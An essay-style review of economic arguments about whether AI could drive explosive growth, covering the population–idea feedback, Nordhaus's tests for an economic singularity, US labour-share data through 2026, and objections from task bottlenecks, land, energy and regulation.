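# Critiques of applying the population–idea feedback to forecasts of explosive growth from AI

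## The argument that more minds mean faster growth, and its extension to AI

Some growth economists explain the world economy's long-run acceleration by a population–idea feedback, in which more people find more ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In rich countries, higher output stopped leading to larger populations about 140 years ago, and growth has been roughly steady since 1900. Some forecasters, including Tom Davidson in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), now argue that AI could restore the feedback. If a computer can do a person's work, an economy can add workers by building computers instead of waiting for births.

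The forecasts in dispute are of "explosive growth", which *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so growth would have to be roughly ten times as fast. Because output is compared with its previous maximum, a rebound after a disaster does not count. Critics argue that current data show no sign of such an acceleration, that scarce inputs or regulation would hold output back, and that copies of an AI system may not add to research as extra scientists do.

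### People as the source of ideas

The economist Julian Simon gave the first link of the loop its best-known defence in *The Ultimate Resource*, first published in 1981 and later revised. He argued that a larger and richer population pushes up the price of a scarce material, and the high price leads inventors and entrepreneurs to look for new supplies and substitutes. Many fail, but those who succeed make the material cheaper than it was before the shortage. This was his answer to opponents who held that more people must share a fixed stock of resources. Simon added that people are the one important resource that has been growing scarcer, as measured by the cost of hiring them. He conceded that extra people are a burden in the short run, since children need schools before they produce anything.

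Simon's chapter on "Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity" argues that improvements come from human minds, so their number depends on how many minds there are. His inventors are not only scientists. They include a dispatcher who finds a better way to deploy ten taxis and two Illinois men who put a motor on a drywall hoist. The obvious objection is that China and India had the most people but did not lead the world in technology. Simon blamed poverty, which limits schooling, and bad government, which he thought had held China back for centuries. He called political and economic structure the crucial determinant of how fast an economy develops, so his claim about population holds only when comparing societies with similar institutions.

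*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) turned the idea into a model with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists (economists call ideas "non-rival" for this reason). Twice as many people then make technology grow twice as fast. The second assumption comes from Malthus. When better technology lifts income per head above a certain level, population grows until income falls back, so population rises in step with technology. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, so each doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it differs from exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant.

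Kremer compared the prediction with estimates of world population going back a million years. Around the year 1 there were some 170 million people, and the population was growing by about 0.06% a year. In 1800 there were 900 million, growing by 0.6%, and in 1960 three billion, growing by 2%. Across 37 intervals, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each extra billion people. He also looked at five regions that had lost contact with one another some 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. But this comparison rests on only five cases, and Davidson notes a rival explanation, that Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

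The model applies to the world as a whole rather than to single countries. In Kremer's example, Belgium is rich because it can use technology that people elsewhere invented. Faster growth also doesn't have to mean better lives. Kuruc (2024), in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History*, argues that a larger population brings forward both the ideas and the people who will enjoy them, so each person may live sooner but no better than before. Forecasts of explosive growth are about the speed of growth, which he doesn't challenge.

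### How the loop broke

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and extended it. The curve reached an infinite number of people on Friday, 13 November 2026, a prediction that Kremer presumes was a joke.

Kremer's fuller model explains why population growth eventually slowed. As people grow richer, they have more surviving children at low incomes but fewer at high incomes, partly because higher wages make the time spent raising a child more costly. Davidson dates this change, called the demographic transition, to about 1880 in developed countries. After that, more output raised incomes rather than population. Labour was no longer an accumulable input, meaning one that an economy can increase by reinvesting its output, although machines still are.

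Growth did not stop, and the leading explanation is that the number of researchers kept rising. In semi-endogenous growth models, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, ideas drive growth but get harder to find as technology advances. The key quantity is the returns to research, r, which is the percentage rise in technology that eventually follows from a 1% rise in research effort. Its value is usually taken from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Erdil and Besiroglu use to get a figure of about 0.32 for the US economy. At that value, research effort must grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. If the number of researchers levels off, technological growth slows towards zero.

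These models therefore predict that economic growth will slow without advanced AI, because population growth is slowing. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth explains the steady economic growth of the past century, and he expects growth to decline without such AI. He also considered whether growth stopped accelerating because returns to research fell sharply in the twentieth century. He concluded that this was probably not the reason, because in several growth models, if population had kept responding to output, growth would have kept accelerating even at the poor returns Bloom's group measured. This evidence comes from models, though, and Davidson acknowledges that the question is open.

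### How AI would close it again

Davidson asks the reader to imagine that Google announces robots that can do any task a human worker can do, at lower cost. Total labour is then human labour plus AI labour, and output can be spent on more AI labour. This restarts the population–idea feedback, with new AI systems taking the place of births. The same argument can be made by treating AI as equipment. A firm that keeps buying laptops soon runs out of people to use them, and further laptops add nothing. An AI system replaces both the laptop and its user, so this limit no longer applies.

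Whether growth then speeds up depends on a condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive. Suppose AI can do all the work in the economy. Every input apart from technology is now something money can buy: factories, computers and the AI workers that run on them. Call the whole stock K. Output is then

Y = A × K^d

where A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of inputs does not explain, and d is the returns to scale, the percentage rise in output when K rises by 1% and technology stays fixed. The standard case for d = 1 is replication. Build a second copy of every factory, with the same AI staff, and output doubles without a single new idea. If something cannot be copied, land for example, d falls below 1.

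Suppose output grows at a steady rate g, with fixed shares of it going to investment and research. The stock K then also grows at g, which adds d × g to output growth. Research spending grows at g too, and once technology has caught up, this adds r × g. Together, the inputs make output grow at (r + d) × g. If r + d equals 1, this rate is g and growth stays steady. If r + d is greater than 1, output grows faster than g, which makes the inputs grow faster in turn, so growth accelerates. If r + d is less than 1, growth declines over time.

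With r at 0.32, an economy that starts at 3% a year fares as follows:

| Returns to scale (d) | r + d | Output growth when inputs grow by 3% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.32 | 3.96% | growth accelerates |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 3.00% | growth stays constant |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 2.76% | growth slows |

The threshold is d = 0.68. This is why Erdil and Besiroglu think the conclusion is hard to avoid. Growth can still accelerate when ideas are as hard to find as Bloom's group estimated and copying is well short of perfect.

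The same arithmetic applies to today's economy, where K does not include human labour. If labour has a weight of 0.7 in production, a value Erdil and Besiroglu use in another of their models, capital's weight, d, is about 0.3, and r + d is 0.62. At that level, reinvestment alone cannot sustain growth, so the number of people must also grow. AI changes this by raising d from 0.3 towards 1, even if it does not make research any easier.

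The condition shows that growth accelerates, but not how quickly it reaches 30%. At d = 0.7 the sum is only 1.02, so the rise could be very slow. Taken literally, the equations also imply infinite output in finite time. Davidson replies that a model can be accurate within a range and fail beyond it, and that physical limits would end the process at some point. The derivation also assumes that AI does every task. Whether growth could pass 30% even without better technology depends on a separate question, how many AI workers an economy could afford.

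Davidson wrote his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A colleague there had estimated about an 80% chance of AI by 2100 that would raise world growth to 20–30% a year, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reason to dismiss that estimate. He weighed the long acceleration in growth before 1900, and the models that explain it, against two pieces of contrary evidence. Growth in the richest economies had been about 2% per head a year for 150 years, and every expert in a survey thought it 90% likely that growth per head would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. He concluded that economics did not rule the forecast out. He put the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%, based on at least a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would be developed in time and at least a one-in-three chance that it would have this effect.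 An appendix puts the overall probability at about 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu quote the 30% as if it assumed that advanced AI arrives, but Davidson's figure does not assume this. Their own estimate is about even odds, given near-complete automation.

### Doubts about the history

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little support in the data for part of the argument's appeal, which is that feedback between population and ideas seems to have accelerated growth before. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded archaeological series were, if anything, weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Growth did rise in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off change explains that at least as well as a trend going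 back ten thousand years.

Kremer had anticipated some of this criticism. He pointed out that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide his result, and that leaving out everything before 200 BC hardly alters the estimate. The second point is weaker than it seems, because a straight line through the data depends heavily on the ten of his 37 intervals with more than a billion people. Those ten are all from 1850 onwards, and nobody disputes that growth was higher by then.

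Garfinkel also reports that Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data. The result is fragile because growth accelerates only if r + d > 1, and whether the sum exceeds 1 depends on the inputs and land share assumed. In Kremer's simplest version, people are the only accumulable input, and he offers one-third as a generous estimate of land's share, which leaves d at about 0.67. With the modern r of 0.32, the sum is 0.99, just below the threshold. If the model includes capital and land's share is only 0.1, as Kremer assumes elsewhere in the paper, the sum is 1.22.

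In the comments on Garfinkel's draft, a reviewer argued that throwing out the bad data removes one point in favour of steady acceleration, but also one of the main points against it. The reviewer added that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with decent data. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who has used the loop to argue that AI could transform the economy, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit. That seems about right, since the data don't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in one or two large jumps, and a history of jumps would not rule out another.

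Another objection is that institutions are a more fundamental cause of growth than the number of people or ideas, a view held by economists such as Douglass North, and Daron Acemoglu with Simon Johnson and James Robinson. Julian Simon's own evidence supports them. He cites North and South Korea, and East and West Germany, as pairs in which political systems, rather than population, explain all of the economic difference. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this should lower confidence that a larger workforce is enough for faster growth. They add that the case for AI remains persuasive even if the population–idea loop explains the past poorly, because that case depends only on the model's description of the inputs to production and research.

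Their reply is logically sound, because they take r from modern American data and d from the thought experiment about copying factories, and neither depends on how many people were alive in 5000 BC. But if the distant past does not count as evidence, nobody has observed the loop accelerating an economy, and the forecast applies a model fitted to one kind of economy to another. Davidson concedes a similar point about semi-endogenous models. The recent data that support them come from a period when labour could not be accumulated, which is a reason to doubt their predictions for a world where it can.

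## Nordhaus's tests of whether growth is about to accelerate

Recent data might show whether growth has begun to accelerate, even if the distant past cannot settle whether AI will speed it up. The Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus designed tests to check for this. He circulated a draft in September 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in 2021. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) dates the "Singularity" from when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, below the 30% that defines explosive growth. Nordhaus concluded that it was not near. In the introduction to the 2021 article, he called that conclusion tentative and offered the tests as a source of early warning.

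### A model in which information replaces labour

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. Labour is fixed or grows slowly. Information capital, meaning computers, software and related equipment, improves quickly, and firms can also buy more of it. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but Nordhaus points out that this alone implies nothing about the whole economy, because people can't eat electronic output and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily information capital can replace everything else.

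Output growth in the model is a weighted average of labour growth and capital growth, where capital growth counts both quantity and quality. In competitive markets, the weight on capital equals the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. This weight changes over time, with the ratio of capital's share to labour's share growing at (σ − 1)/σ times capital growth minus labour growth.

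Suppose that capital's share starts at 40%, that effective capital grows by 13% a year and that labour does not grow. Output then grows by 5.2% a year at first. Thirty years later the three cases look like this:

| σ | Capital share after 30 years | Output growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 21% | 2.7% |
| 1.00 | 40% | 5.2% |
| 1.25 | 58% | 7.6% |

These figures assume capital keeps growing at 13%. In the full model, faster output growth also increases investment, so capital grows faster too. If σ stays above 1, capital's share approaches 100%, labour no longer limits output, and growth rises without bound. If σ stays below 1, labour's share approaches 100%, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

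Nordhaus ran a simulation with σ at 1.25, constant labour and capital productivity rising by 10% a year. Economic growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%, and it exceeded the chart's range after about 70 years. Wages were growing by 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income was heading towards zero. If capital productivity rises more slowly, the same happens much later.

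### The test on consumer spending

Growth could also rise if consumers shift their spending towards the products that improve fastest. The economist William Baumol feared the reverse. When one sector improves quickly and another hardly at all, the first sector's products become relatively cheaper. If people don't buy much more of them, they spend a growing share of their money on the stagnant sector, and overall growth slows. Even if spending did shift towards the fastest-improving sector, growth would not be unlimited, because consumption can grow no faster than that sector's output.

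Nordhaus used US data on 89 categories of consumption, with some series going back to 1929, and compared changes in each category's relative price with changes in its share of spending. With all periods pooled, a category whose relative price fell by 1% lost about 0.2% of its share. These shifts slowed total consumption growth by only about 0.1% a year.

The result is weaker for 1990 to 2013, when cheaper categories tended to gain share instead, although the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The combined share of spending on six information-technology categories also rose while their prices fell. The evidence for a drag therefore comes mostly from the years before computers mattered much to consumers.

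### Six tests on production

The other tests concern production, where the model does allow growth without limit. Nordhaus began with σ. Published estimates of σ for capital and labour ranged from 0.7 in US manufacturing to about 1.25 in a study of many countries. His own estimate for US business from 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 if technology improves capital and labour equally, but 0.66 if it can persistently favour one. For information capital, he found values above 1 over the long run, but only 0.6 for computers after 2000. He called the test ambiguous. A later essay, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, puts most estimates for capital and labour well below 1, which would make the result negative.

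His second test was whether productivity growth is rising. Total factor productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and then fell. It averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014, so this test was negative.

The test of capital's share of income was positive. The share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000. At the faster pace it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus did not know why the share was rising and warned that housing and measurement problems might account for much of the increase.

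The fourth test was whether the capital stock was growing faster than output, after correcting for quality. It was not. The ratio of capital to output fell by 0.5% a year from 1960 to 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012. Information equipment grew faster than output, but there was too little of it to raise the overall ratio.

The other positive result came from the makeup of the capital stock. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 4.6% of private capital in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012. Nordhaus calculated that information capital would take more than a century to become dominant at that pace. Computers' share had fallen since 1990, from 0.7% to 0.5%.

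Last, he considered whether official statistics were missing a boom. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that they failed to capture what Silicon Valley was producing. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians underestimate how much better an airline's computers have become, the airline will seem to get more output from the same inputs. Hidden progress should therefore appear as faster productivity growth in industries that use information technology. Between 1987 and 2014, only the makers of computers and electronics had unusually fast productivity growth, at about 8% a year, and growth did not generally accelerate elsewhere.

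This check does not cover what consumers buy directly, about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculated that missing productivity growth of 10% a year in those products would make the national figure too low by 0.025 percentage points a year. The correct result is 0.25 points, since 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%. That is a quarter of measured productivity growth, but still far too small to hide growth approaching 20% a year.

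### How much the tests can reveal

Nordhaus models growth that accelerates as information substitutes for labour, and he distinguishes this from models in which growth accelerates through the production of ideas. In his simulation, technology improves by 10% a year regardless of how much the economy spends on research. He set idea-based models aside partly because they assumed no diminishing returns to inventive effort. The current argument for explosive growth doesn't need that assumption, because Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, r + d > 1, can hold even when ideas get much harder to find.

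None of the six tests measures r, so they bear on the population–idea feedback only indirectly. The most relevant is capital's share, because in competitive markets it measures d, the extra output from extra capital. At their r of 0.32, growth would begin to accelerate once capital's share passed 68%, earlier than Nordhaus's 80%. Growth at that point could still be far below 20%.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had built his own model of growth with machine intelligence, noted in *Failed Singularity Model* (2015) that the data contradicted four of the draft's six predictions and that the best estimates of σ were below 1. He accepted that many other models of a singularity were possible, but he thought this one set a good standard, and he challenged believers to find a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better.

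Models like Erdil and Besiroglu's provide a partial response to Nordhaus. They predict no acceleration while the economy still needs human labour, so today's slow growth and the data Nordhaus collected are consistent with them but lend them little support.

The same feature leads to the objection that full automation may be a threshold that the tests could not detect much in advance. In one of Nordhaus's own examples, an airline goes from two pilots per aircraft to one, which doubles output per pilot. When it goes from one to none, the number of pilots no longer limits how many aircraft can fly. The first change would look like ordinary productivity growth in the statistics, with no sign that the second was coming. Estimates of σ have a similar weakness, because they measure how well past machines, which needed people to run them, replaced labour. An AI system that does a worker's whole job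 could have a much higher σ, which data from 1948 to 2014 could not show.

This objection is strong against the projection that an acceleration is a century or more away, which assumes that trends from before modern AI will continue unchanged. It is weaker against using the tests to tell whether an acceleration has started. An economy cannot run on AI workers until firms have built the computers, factories and power stations those workers need, and that investment would appear in the capital data. Income would also move from wages to the owners of those machines. The warning could be a few years rather than the decades in Nordhaus's simulation, depending on how fast firms can build.

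The results arguably also deserve some weight as a forecast. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant counted them as evidence against an early singularity. The participant reasoned that fast and slow periods tend to persist, so about 40 years of relative stagnation should push the expected date back by at least 20 to 40 years. On economic arguments alone, the participant would probably put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, while still giving a meaningful chance to an early one. The participant also thought that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-run data and on strong assumptions about technology. The tests justify some doubt about early dates, but not confidence that the change is a century away.

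### The indicators in 2026

Nordhaus hoped others would keep a running scoreboard, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now does. Its Transformation Tracker follows 12 US series and uses three of his six tests. On 1 July 2026 it rated two series as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and its researchers saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

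| Nordhaus's test | His verdict in 2017 | Stanford's rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to estimate promptly |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong |
| Rising capital–output ratio | Negative | Dropped, direction unclear |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, but over a century away | One series strong, two mild |
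| Gains missing from the statistics | Negative | Dropped, hard to measure |

The lab dropped the capital–output ratio because a transformation could push it either way. Firms might install a lot of equipment before it raises output much, which would raise the ratio. Once capital no longer needs workers, however, each unit should produce more and more, which would lower it. Nordhaus's own equations also imply this later fall, since when output depends on capital alone and each machine improves by 10% a year, output per machine rises by 10% a year. His negative result on this test is therefore weaker evidence than the one on productivity.

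A series can be rated "strong" without having sped up. The lab estimates each series' trend and normal fluctuations from data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. A series is rated strong if its average over the past year is at or above the 95th percentile of those simulations. A share that has risen steadily by 0.47 points a year since 2010 would now stand about 7.5 points above the flat baseline. The lab chose this test because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence. Both strong series, the capital share and the share of software and research in business capital, are continuing old upward trends. They fit a slow approach to faster growth, of the kind Nordhaus projected, at least as well as a sudden one.

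Two of the added series come closer to the idea of AI workers building more AI workers. They track the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no paid human labour at any stage. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak earlier this century. The mild signals are in real interest rates, electricity generation and two measures of information capital. One of those two measures, the share of information-processing equipment in business equipment, has climbed back to its level of the early 2000s.

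Later figures do not change these findings much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that US output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Within that quarter it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, but only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of a new trend, and even 3.6% is far below what the model predicts close to a singularity.

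The movement in income shares is clearer. Workers received 52.8% of income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960, in the series charted in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Workers' total compensation divided by gross domestic income, a different measure, was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

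Nordhaus counted all non-labour income as capital income, which puts capital's share at about 47% today. If that share keeps rising by 0.42 percentage points a year, the rate he measured for US business after 2000, it will pass 68% in about 50 years and 80% shortly after 2100. The record low in labour's share has hardly changed his projected date.

AI is also not an obvious cause of most of the shift. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the labour share's fall to 2001, long before current AI systems existed (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Phillips points to workers' weaker bargaining position over the past five years or so. If employers are keeping more of the income because workers have less bargaining power, a higher capital share does not show that machines can replace people, and it overstates d.

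In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) similarly find booming investment and rising adoption, but no broad change in productivity. Output per hour grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but the differences between more and less exposed industries have been fairly steady. They note that productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies arrived years after the investment, so a large effect could still appear after 2026. A widening gap between the most and least exposed industries could be an early sign of such an effect, although these industries may have been on different paths for reasons unrelated to AI.

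## Whether bottlenecks, regulation or weak demand would stop the acceleration

Economic data up to 2026 show no clear acceleration, but they cannot show what would limit growth once AI does most of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu listed nine objections to explosive growth and judged how likely each was to block it. They rated five "unlikely" (10–33%) to do so: regulation, inputs such as land that investment cannot quickly increase, slow automation, AI systems that do not reliably do what people want, and official statistics that miss the growth. They rated the other four "very unlikely" (1–10%): research becoming harder, a preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits. Overall, they still gave only about even odds of explosive growth this century, given near-complete automation.

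Nine objections could together make explosive growth unlikely even if each one would probably fail. If the five more serious objections each had a 20% chance of succeeding, the other four each had a 5% chance, and all nine were independent, the chance that none succeeded would be 0.8⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu give a higher figure, even odds, because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be 80%, so even odds implies a partial overlap.

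The objections overlap partly because several depend on σ. These objections leave some tasks to humans, which matters only if other tasks cannot easily substitute for them. The objections also depend on how useful AI is. If AI achieves less than the models assume, firms will invest less in automation and governments will give up less by restricting it. If it is very capable, it may overcome several obstacles at once. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low. But because the objections share these factors, evidence of one serious bottleneck should increase concern about the others.

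### How much a few slow tasks hold back

Charles Jones, who developed the semi-endogenous models, calls bottlenecks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person must still decide what to compute.

How much this matters depends on σ, which here measures how easily more of one task can replace another, and on f, the share of tasks that AI cannot do cheaply. Suppose σ is below 1 and AI makes all the other tasks nearly free. If workers and equipment cannot move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

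(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

If they can move, the factor is

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

The second result is larger by a factor of exactly 1/f. For example, when only a tenth of the tasks remain, each can have ten times as many workers.

| Share not automated (f) | σ | Rise in output if inputs stay put | Rise if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold |
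| 1/4 | 1/3 | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 1/10 | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The 100-fold rise is Erdil and Besiroglu's example. The 1.2-fold rise comes from a scenario in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) in which AI does all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. An earlier version, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, had a gain of 50% because it set σ at 0.5. In a later article by Jones, replacing half of all inputs raises GDP by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The first formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2.

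In the table, reducing f from two-thirds to a tenth at σ = 0.3 raises the gain only from 1.2-fold to 2.7-fold. Letting freed inputs move raises it further to 27-fold, and a higher σ brings it to 100-fold. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether displaced office workers can become nurses or electricians. Many could over a few decades, but few could within a year or two. Sudden automation would therefore produce a smaller gain at first, while slow automation would spread a larger gain over more years.

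Jones and Tonetti have the better argument about σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti note that such estimates overstate σ, because cheaper machines also lead firms to automate more tasks. They also point to computers' share of US business income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew rapidly. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen.

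Even at σ = 0.3, output could rise 27-fold if AI left only a tenth of tasks to people. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have little information about this share, f, and no obvious reason to put it below 25%. It could be that high if AI systems make too many errors to work unsupervised, or if people deliberately keep important decisions. They think unreliable AI could plausibly block explosive growth if f is 25% and σ is 1/3. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat the same values as enough for explosive growth, because output would rise eightfold. The two claims are compatible because an eightfold rise averages at least 30% a year only if it takes less than eight years.

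The formulas also assume that automated tasks become almost free. If AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even if AI can do every task.

### How quickly AI takes over tasks

A 100-fold rise in output averages 30% a year only if it takes less than 18 years, but growth can be uneven. Suppose σ is 0.5, displaced workers find other tasks, and AI's share of tasks rises steadily from zero to 90% over 40 years. Output then grows by less than 5% in the first year but by about 50% in the last, and growth passes 30% in each of the final three years. The last tasks to be automated add the most growth because by then they are limiting total output. Erdil and Besiroglu use this point to answer the objection that automation will be slow, and they think 30 to 40 years is about the longest the transition could take.

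The late surge disappears if the last tasks are the hardest to automate. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% would require AI to take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% a year in US business since 1950, which implies growth of about 2.5% by the same formula. Explosive growth would therefore need automation about ten times as fast as in the past.

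That historical estimate is rough. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. They infer from the results that machines have improved at least 3.6% a year faster than workers. If the true automation rate were half as high, that minimum would fall to 0.1%.

The model contains a feedback loop in which research improves machines, machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the first of two simulations, machines keep improving at the pace seen across US business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before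 2060 unless some tasks always need human labour. If some do, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their work.

The second simulation forecasts explosive growth within about 35 years. In this model, weak links delay the acceleration, but they prevent it only if some tasks always need people. In a May 2026 talk, Jones summarized the result as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" and showed a newer run in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. However, the fast case starts with too high a growth rate, 4.2%, which is about twice the actual US rate. Machines outside the computer industry have therefore not yet begun to improve as quickly as this case assumes.

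In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper, Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would direct research towards bottlenecks, where improvements earn the most. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" that investment can multiply, and argues that AI may change how productive research is in ways that cannot be inferred from past decades' data. The first point is the strongest. The model already lets a machine replace a worker completely at any task, so a digital worker differs mainly in becoming useful at many tasks at once. Coey concedes that "It takes a model to beat a model" but offers no alternative simulation.

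A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor disputes the timing. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class as examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades. The post predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. It adds that σ will stop mattering once the remaining weak links are things like energy. That goes too far, because scarce energy would also limit output more severely at a low σ. However, firms can build power stations much faster than a population can grow. Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for caution about robots, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race between driverless vehicles.

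### Land and energy

Some inputs would stay scarce even if AI did all the work. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about 100-fold without using either more efficiently, which is enough for explosive growth if full automation arrives within 20 years. The land figure is generous because it counts farms and forests as land available for building.

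These figures show how far output could rise, but not how fast firms could build. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and once reached about 15%, and argue that AI-assisted construction would only need to double the higher rate. Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), replies that China started from a much lower base and could copy what richer countries had already built. An economy at the technological frontier would also have to invent what it builds. Erdil and Besiroglu started from a 40% chance that inputs of this kind would block the acceleration, since growth has sped up about thirtyfold since early farming and met one major bottleneck, slow population growth, along the way. They lowered that estimate after considering land, energy and construction, but did not calculate a precise replacement.

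### Regulation

Governments could limit the computing power used to train AI, restrict the data it is trained on, or ban it from certain jobs. A rule that a human must supervise AI in courts or hospitals would raise f, even if the AI needed no help. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the need for large data centres makes AI easier to regulate than it once seemed. But better software steadily reduces the computing power needed for a given level of performance. They cite estimates that this requirement halved every 9 to 16 months for image recognition. A limit on training would therefore need ever wider surveillance to remain effective.

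They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Strict rules have held back nuclear power in many countries, where giving it up cost relatively little. Arms control has only slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because they offer such a large military advantage. AI could offer military power and enormous wealth, so each government would have strong reasons to break an agreement to restrict it.

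Their historical example is Britain, which banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans as futile. This shows how hard it is for one country to keep a valuable technology from others. It is weaker evidence on whether governments can restrict a technology at home, since Britain was eager to use its own machines.

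A few permissive countries might also not be enough at first. A country with a fifth of world output would have to grow by 150% in a year to raise world output by 30% on its own. But if it kept growing faster than the rest, its share of world output would rise, and other governments would come under pressure to follow.

Hammond argues that if growth broke through existing rules, it would bring "massive property rights violations" and change the whole institutional system. Property owners can refuse to sell, neighbours can challenge a building permit, and courts take years to settle disputes. Most rich countries already have these limits, so they do not depend on a new global agreement about AI. This is a stronger objection than a possible ban on training, though Hammond does not estimate how much growth current institutions could allow. Governments could also change the rules if the gains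 were large enough.

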